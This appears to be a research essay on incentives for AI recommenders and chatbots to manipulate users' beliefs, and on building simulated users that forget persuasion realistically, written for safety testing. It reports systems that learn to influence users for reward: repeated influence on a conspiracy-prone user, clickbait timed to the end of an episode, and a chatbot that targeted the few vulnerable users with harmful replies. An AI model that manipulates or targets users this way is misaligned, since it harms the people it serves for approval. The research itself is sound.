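Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. Adding population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. Context swapping had no clear effect on these changes.

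The outer loop increased these shifts only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, and reduced them among less accurate ones. A test that uses a weak learner could therefore miss an incentive that a stronger one would act on.

### Bob and the reward that changes with him

Carroll and colleagues provide a framework for calculating when influence pays. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, by adding a cognitive state. This covers anything that affects how a person judges the system, such as preferences, beliefs or mood. The system's actions can change the cognitive state, and the same action can earn a different reward afterwards. If the person judges each step as they are at that moment, the total over H steps is:

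total reward = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + ... + R(θ_H₋₁, a_H₋₁)

Here θ is the person's cognitive state and a is the system's action, with the step number attached to each. (The full version also includes the state of the outside world.)

Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist from earlier, has two cognitive states, natural and influenced. Conspiracy content earns a reward of −100 in his natural state and 100 in his influenced state. Doing nothing earns 10 in his natural state and −100 in his influenced state, because he then wants the content. Doing nothing also returns him to his natural state immediately. These rewards give the following totals.

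| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence once, then stop | Influence at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −200 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −190 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | −120 | 800 |

Influencing Bob at every step is the best policy for any horizon above two, even though the change in him disappears as soon as the system stops. Influencing him only once never produces a net gain within these horizons, but each repetition earns its own reward.

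An enforced pause would remove the incentive. If Bob opened the app only every other day and returned to his natural state in between, every showing would incur a penalty of 100. A program that resets him between conversations has the same effect when each conversation lasts one or two steps, but not when it lasts three or more.

The timing of Bob's rating also matters. If he judged the whole interaction at the end, as the person he had become, a single showing would earn 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to how chatbots are usually trained on human preferences, where people judge replies after reading them. A persuasive reply can then change the person judging it, so an incentive to influence people doesn't require a long horizon.

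The calculation can't establish whether influence is harmful. The same numbers apply to Diana, who dislikes her AI trainer's nudges to exercise when she is tired but welcomes them once she feels energetic. A test might show that a system gains by changing its users, but a person still has to decide whether the change is manipulation.

### Why a shorter horizon isn't always safer

Shortening the horizon to two steps would protect Bob. A system can't complete influence that takes more steps than its horizon covers, and when it can complete the influence, it may not gain enough before the horizon ends to outweigh what it loses by trying.

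But a short horizon also hides later losses, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could make it worthwhile to get users addicted.

Influencing the user can be the better policy only at intermediate horizons. In one of their invented examples, leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence gives the higher total reward only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested this case at 5 steps and again at 20 would find no incentive to influence the user either time.

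The end of an episode can also create an incentive. In the clickbait example, the best policy for an episode of fixed length is to show proper news until the last step and then show clickbait, because users would lose trust only after the episode ends. A system that always planned two or more steps ahead, with no final step, would keep showing news. Misbehaviour in the last turn of a test conversation may therefore result from the reset, and long-term users might never see it.

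### Long horizons in short-sighted systems

A developer can lengthen the horizon without intending to. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, picking the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. That prediction depended partly on what the system would recommend next. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the results should eventually make it behave as if it had planned the whole session, provided its predictions are accurate. They note that changing conditions and other parts of a real recommender could weaken the effect.

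Chatbot developers also use signals connected to long-term results. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts Love Reactions, a form of positive user feedback. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlates with user retention. Rewarding retention directly would extend the horizon, but the correlation alone doesn't, because training still rewards the predicted reaction.

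The predicted reaction rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate across ten past updates to the chatbot. The researchers therefore suggest using the prediction, together with checks on safety and accuracy, to help decide which changes to release. This way of choosing between versions is a kind of outer loop. If a developer instead compared versions by how users reacted after months of conversation, the choice could favour versions that had made their users easier to please, even if training rewarded only single replies.

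### The trial with longer conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to find out whether a longer horizon makes a chatbot trained on simulated approval more harmful. In exploratory runs, they extended the horizon from one or two steps to as many as ten. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the short conversations. They concluded that their training method did not optimize well enough over longer conversations.

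Their method helps to explain the difficulty. It gives each conversation a single score and treats every reply in the best and worst conversations as a good or bad example. In a ten-step conversation, a push that lowers reward at first and a later reply that exploits it would each get the same credit as each of the eight ordinary replies. The chatbot also finds new behaviour only through random variation, so it would have to produce both the push and the later reply by chance in the same conversation.

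The environments may also have offered little extra incentive. Training on short conversations had already made the chatbot's behaviour extreme, so it could not have become much more extreme.

We therefore can't conclude from this result that long-run incentives are weak. These environments may have lacked such an incentive, or the training method may have been unable to learn from it. To tell these apart, researchers could run the same method on a task with a known delayed reward, such as an adapted version of Krueger and colleagues' game. If the method couldn't learn to collect that reward, we would learn very little about long-run incentives from its failure to produce more manipulation.

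### Training over whole conversations since 2025

Several newer projects train assistants over whole conversations with simulated users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the reward is the average rating across all turns. An assistant could therefore earn a higher reward with a response that gets a poor rating early on but leads to enough better ratings later.

In *MIMESIS* (2026), the assistant holds several complete conversations for each task, and training favours replies from the conversations that score well compared with the others. The method also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. These notes could reduce the difficulty Williams and colleagues had, because they help to identify which reply affected the outcome. They might also help an assistant learn which replies change a user's mind, whether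 the change helps or harms the user.

Developers have practical reasons to reward whole conversations. *UserRL* (2025), which trained assistants in eight simulated environments, found that scoring the whole conversation worked better than finely distinguishing between turns. But a whole-conversation score also credits an early attempt to influence the user with the reward it leads to later.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared training over several turns with training on single replies, in which the assistant continues a real conversation and receives feedback only on its next message. Training over several turns consistently matched or beat the single-reply method only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like. A developer with a poor simulator may therefore do better with single replies, which would hide incentives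 to change the user now for reward later. Even then, if a real conversation began with a user who already wanted harmful content, like the influenced Bob, training would reward the assistant for supplying it.

In these projects, the reward covers at most one conversation. *Momento* carries a simulated user's memory, long-term goals and preferences from session to session, but it was built to evaluate assistants, not to train them. An assistant whose training reward covers only one conversation may have learned nothing about what it could gain over several, so evaluating it with a returning user wouldn't show how large that gain is.

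What a test can detect depends on how long belief changes last in the user and on the training horizon. The table assumes that the training method is strong enough to find any behaviour that increases reward, and that no outer loop selects systems by their later results. With such a loop, a system trained on short interactions could show behaviour listed in a column further to the right.

| Simulated user | Training counts one reply | Training counts one conversation | Training counts many conversations |
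|---|---|---|---|
| Resets after each conversation | Flattery, lies and other tactics that pay at once | Also pushes that repay their cost before the conversation ends | Nothing further, because no change reaches the next conversation |
| Fades between conversations | Tactics that pay at once, including those that work only on users who are still partly changed | Also pushes that repay their cost before the conversation ends | Also pushes that repay their cost before they fade, and repeated renewals |
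| Stays changed permanently | Tactics that pay at once, including those that work only on users changed earlier | Also pushes that repay their cost before the conversation ends | Also single pushes with lasting gains, whose value the test overstates, but not the renewals that forgetful users would require |

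## Making simulated users forget as people do

A simulated user can forget a change of mind realistically only if the change was realistic. Comparisons of simulated users with people, published in 2026, suggest that the change is often unrealistic, even within a single conversation.

### Belief change message by message

In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5 argued against whichever side each participant leaned towards, and participants reported their belief after every message. One group of 84 people discussed whether social media are making people stupid. Over four exchanges, 44 of them moved an average of about 4 points out of 100 towards the AI's side. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and had partly drifted back by the end. The split mainly reflects how far people moved, so finding finer differences in timing would require a larger sample.

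The researchers then built a simulated user whose beliefs form a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements that each have a probability. For example, the belief that social media make people stupid might depend on the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. Each message from the persuader goes through three steps.

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. For each one, it rates how strongly the argument supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it concerns, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
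2. The program updates the probabilities of those beliefs, and the links carry the change to the statement under discussion.
3. A language model writes the user's reply, based on the updated beliefs.

For a persuader who argues that a statement is true, the second step works roughly like this:

new odds = old odds × (1 + f × u)

Here u ranges from 0, for an argument that favours neither side, to 1, for one that fully supports the persuader. The force f depends on how relevant the argument is and how readily the user responds to that kind of rhetoric. If an argument counts against the persuader, the program divides by the same kind of factor instead.

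Suppose a user gives a statement a probability of 0.30, which is odds of 0.43. An argument with f = 0.5 and u = 0.8 multiplies the odds by 1.4, which raises the probability to 0.375. An equally strong argument on the other side would bring it back to 0.30. Without another argument, it would still be 0.375 a year later, because the rule has no term for time.

The Bayesian user scored 81 on the human-likeness rating mentioned earlier, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for a model given a plain prompt. A model with the network described in its prompt scored only 64, so the benefit apparently comes from calculating the update outside the language model.

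Another test found much less difference between the Bayesian user and the prompted models. The researchers started each simulated user with a real person's beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of other people who had started out similarly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian user and 0.145 for both prompted models. So although the Bayesian user looked more human, it was hardly better at predicting people's final beliefs.

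The choice of simulated user also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues compared five leading models with a program that only repeated that the statement was true or false. Of the six, the program ranked first with the user that had the network in its prompt, second with the plainly prompted user, and last with the Bayesian user. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition shifted the plainly prompted user's belief by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments shifted it by less than one point. Training a system on such a user could teach it to repeat slogans that wouldn't work on people.

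All these data stop at the end of the conversation, and the researchers leave the question of how long belief change lasts to future work. They saw beliefs drift back over minutes, which can't be used to set a rate of forgetting over weeks.

### Which arguments work, and on whom

Simulated users also respond to different arguments than people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite objections and mark the replies that changed their view. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight models took the poster's role and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

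The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters 59% of the time (kappa 0.178), and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 54% of the time (kappa 0.079). These figures are low, but another person who knew only the post might not predict the poster's reaction much better.

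The instructions given to a model can also make it too easy or too hard to persuade. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, 38% of its judgments wrongly accepted a reply and 8% wrongly rejected one. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, the two figures were nearly reversed. Models in general favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more often persuaded by new material.

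*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as simulations of 341 people, using each person's demographic details and personality scores. The people had rated a political statement, seen other participants' ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. The models changed their ratings more than the people did, and their changes matched those of the individuals they represented only weakly. Eleven of the 12 were also more inclined than the people to move towards the other ratings. All 12 were open models, some very small, so stronger models might do better.

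Giving a model a person's actual starting opinion helps it simulate how that person's opinion changes. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who read Reddit comments on three topics. When the models knew a person's starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant bias towards either side, although they changed their opinions more often than people did and usually by less. When the models had to infer the starting opinion from a personal profile, they failed to predict the final one.

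Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" in longer simulations, where each round starts with beliefs that the previous round produced. A returning simulated user has the same problem, because only the first session can start with a real person's belief. Errors may build up in later sessions.

### Storing the belief and letting it fade

A testbed can limit this drift by storing the belief as a number outside the conversation. The text alone is a poor record of what a simulated user believes. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a separate multiple-choice question detected changes of opinion that the persuaded models rarely mentioned in their posts. When two persuaders argued opposite sides, average beliefs ended close to the underlying model's default answer. A prompted user who seems to be returning to an old opinion may therefore be moving towards the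 model's default instead.

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, show that a stored number can control what a simulated user says. Their program scores each argument the user hears, adds the scores to a stored opinion, and tells a language model to write from that position. A second model, which saw only the text, rated the opinion it expressed. These ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the stored opinions. The program has no forgetting over time, but a developer could add it with a rule like this:

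belief now = original belief + sum of (each past shift × R(time since that shift))

R is the retention curve, the share of a belief change that remains over time, including a part that lasts. Suppose a conversation lowers Alice's worry about her health from 0.8 to 0.5, and people keep 40% of such a change after one month and 14% after ten. Her worry would be back up to 0.68 after a month and 0.76 after ten. Before each session, the program would calculate her current level of worry from the date and put it into her prompt. Borrowing a forgetting rate from another simulator would be risky. For example, *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city traffic, recommends rates for memories of events that leave only 4% or 21% after a month.

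The rule assumes that repeated shifts add up. This may be wrong, because Velez and colleagues found no clear build-up over eight weeks, so a developer could also test a version in which repeating an argument only restores what has faded. If opinion in a human control group drifts over the same period, the original belief in the formula should drift with it.

### Differences between people, and memory of being misled

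The same settings won't suit every user. Yang and colleagues used their program to reconstruct the opinions of 2,495 people who took part in online discussions. Of these, 1,379 ended with the opinion they started with, 542 moved towards the arguments they had received, and 400 moved the other way. With one setting for everyone, the program was only slightly more accurate than assuming that nobody changed (an error of 0.466 against 0.489, on a scale from −1 to 1).

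Giving the people who followed the arguments their own setting reduced the error for that group to 0.395, from 0.718 under the assumption that nobody changed. But the researchers had sorted people by their final opinions, which aren't available in advance in a testbed. A testbed can instead draw each simulated user's settings at random from a realistic range. Topics need separate settings too, because the dialogues about conspiracy theories had far more lasting effects than those about politics.

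Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, show how equations can create this variety. One of their rules is:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

If α and β are both 1, the user follows the laws of probability. A β below 1 makes the user underreact to evidence, and an α above 1 makes them give too much weight to their old belief. Large models could follow such rules when prompted, but small ones needed extra training.

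The researchers then trained small models to persuade a mixture of these users. These models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on users who followed the laws of probability, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. A test with one kind of user may therefore underestimate what a system can learn. But training on more realistic users could also produce a better manipulator.

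A simulated user also needs a separate memory of having been misled. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion hardly changed opinions, but participants rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to continue using it, by 0.11 standard deviations, although their trust ratings and actual use over the eight weeks barely differed from the control group's. Suspicion can evidently grow without much change in belief, and users may not act on it at once. The experiment doesn't show how long suspicion lasts, so how fast it fades is another setting to vary.

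### Fitting a curve to two follow-ups

Fitting the curve R(t) = f + (1 − f)exp(−kt) means choosing f, the share of the belief change that lasts, and k, the rate at which the rest decays. The earlier fit set f at 0.14, the share that Hackenburg and colleagues found after about ten months, assuming that the rest had decayed by then. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 40% of the change was left after one month, so k is −ln(0.26/0.86), or about 1.2 per month. This gives the decaying part a half-life of 17 days.

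The curve fits exactly, but it would fit any two falling figures exactly, so the fit doesn't test it. The measurements are also uncertain. The half-life is 23 days if 42% was left after one month and 3% after ten, but 10 days if the figures were 36% and 26%.

Other kinds of curve also pass through the same two points. One is the earlier alternative, in which a quarter of the effect fades slowly and the rest fades fast. Another is a power function, R(t) = 0.4 × t^(−0.46), with t in months. It would exceed 100% during the first four days, so it can't describe that period. The table shows what each curve predicts at other times.

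| Curve | Left after one week | Left after three months | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% residue, 40% left after a month | 79% | 16% | 14% |
| 3% residue, 42% left after a month | 81% | 9% | 3% |
| 26% residue, 36% left after a month | 72% | 26% | 26% |
| Two fading parts | 78% | 22% | 6% |
| Power function | 78% | 24% | 9% |

All five may overstate how much of the effect remains after the first week. They leave at least 72% of it, while Sheen's two experiments found 62% and 36%. Those experiments used different topics and models, but the one-month and ten-month figures also come from different studies, so part of the gap between those two figures may not be due to fading.

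One more follow-up might not settle which curve is right. At three months, the curve with a 14% residue and the power function differ by about one point on the 100-point opinion scale. The ten-month estimate, from 2,782 people, had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. To tell the curves apart, researchers would need several times as many people or a treatment with a larger immediate effect. They would learn most by following the same people from the first week onwards.

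### Recontacting the simulated users

Once a testbed has a fading rule, a developer can check it by repeating a human follow-up study in simulation. The developer randomly assigns simulated users to a persuasive system or a neutral chat, advances the simulated date and asks the same questions again, then compares how much of the belief change remains with the human figure and its margin of error. The check must use a delay or topic that wasn't used to set the rule; otherwise the rule is bound to pass. Gong and colleagues propose tests of whether a simulated life stays consistent and develops coherently, but a simulated user could pass them and still forget at the wrong rate.

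The human answers should also be newer than the language model's training data, or the model may already have seen them. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) took this precaution when it tested how well a model predicts changes in people's views of the economy. It surveyed American adults in September, October and November 2026, and 1,034 of the original 1,999 answered the main questions all three times. The panel tracked ordinary changes of opinion, so it can't show how much of an induced change people retain. A persuasion study on the same schedule would also need a randomly assigned control group and enough participants to allow for half of them dropping out.

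### Reporting a range

Because the human figures are so uncertain, developers should report results for simulated users who forget at several different rates, including one who resets and one who never forgets. *More Than Irrational* (2025) does something similar for a different kind of memory, training simulated agents at decay rates from perfect memory to immediate forgetting. Ideally, a developer testing for manipulation would retrain the system at each rate, because a system trained on forgetful users may never have learned what works on users who forget more slowly.

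The table gives the residue at which manipulation becomes worthwhile in the earlier example of Alice's weekly conversations. The discount is again 0.99, and 40% of the effect is left after a month.

| Approval lost by making the push | Residue above which the push pays | Result for a residue of 3% to 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | Pays even with no residue | Always pays |
| 10 units | About 6% | Pays over most of the range |
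| 20 units | About 17% | Pays only in the upper part |
| 50 units | No possible residue is high enough | Never pays |

A developer could draw firm conclusions about the first and last of these pushes despite the poor data. For the other two, the answer depends on a quantity that nobody has measured precisely, and a single test result would not show this dependence.

### Why not assume the worst?

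A safety tester may prefer simulated users who never forget, because a model then gains the most reward from each belief it changes. If a strong training method finds no way to gain reward by changing these users' beliefs, it is unlikely to find one with people who forget, so this is a reasonable first test. The assumption may even be fairly accurate for some beliefs over a few months, since the dialogues about conspiracy theories lost little of their effect in two months.

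Tests that treat belief change as permanent can understate the risk of manipulation. They miss the incentive to keep renewing a belief as it fades, and if distrust is permanent too, they can make manipulation look less rewarding than it is. For a single attempt at manipulation, the worst case is a user whose new belief lasts but whose distrust fades quickly.

A positive result is also hard to interpret, because many attempts at manipulation that work on simulated users who never forget would not work on real people. A developer who wants to know which problems to fix first needs to test with more realistic rates of forgetting as well.

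### The few who stay persuaded

An average retention of 14% could mean that everyone keeps a seventh of the change, or that a seventh of people keep all of it and everyone else eventually loses it. In the example, a push is worth about 17.5 units on average in either case, but in the second case it is worth 100 units with the people who stay persuaded and about 4 with the rest.

A push that loses 20 units on average would then be a bad policy for users in general, but it would gain 80 units from each person who stays persuaded, so a system that could recognize those people would have an incentive to push them. This kind of targeting is plausible, because the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out the 2% of simulated users whose approval it could win with harmful replies. Giving every simulated user the average retention would remove this incentive from the test.

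Developers can run the test with both kinds of simulated population, since the average retention measured in people is consistent with either. Follow-up studies can test whether traits measured beforehand, such as how settled someone's opinion is, predict higher retention in a group, though they can't identify which individuals stayed persuaded. A system could use the same traits to choose whom to target.
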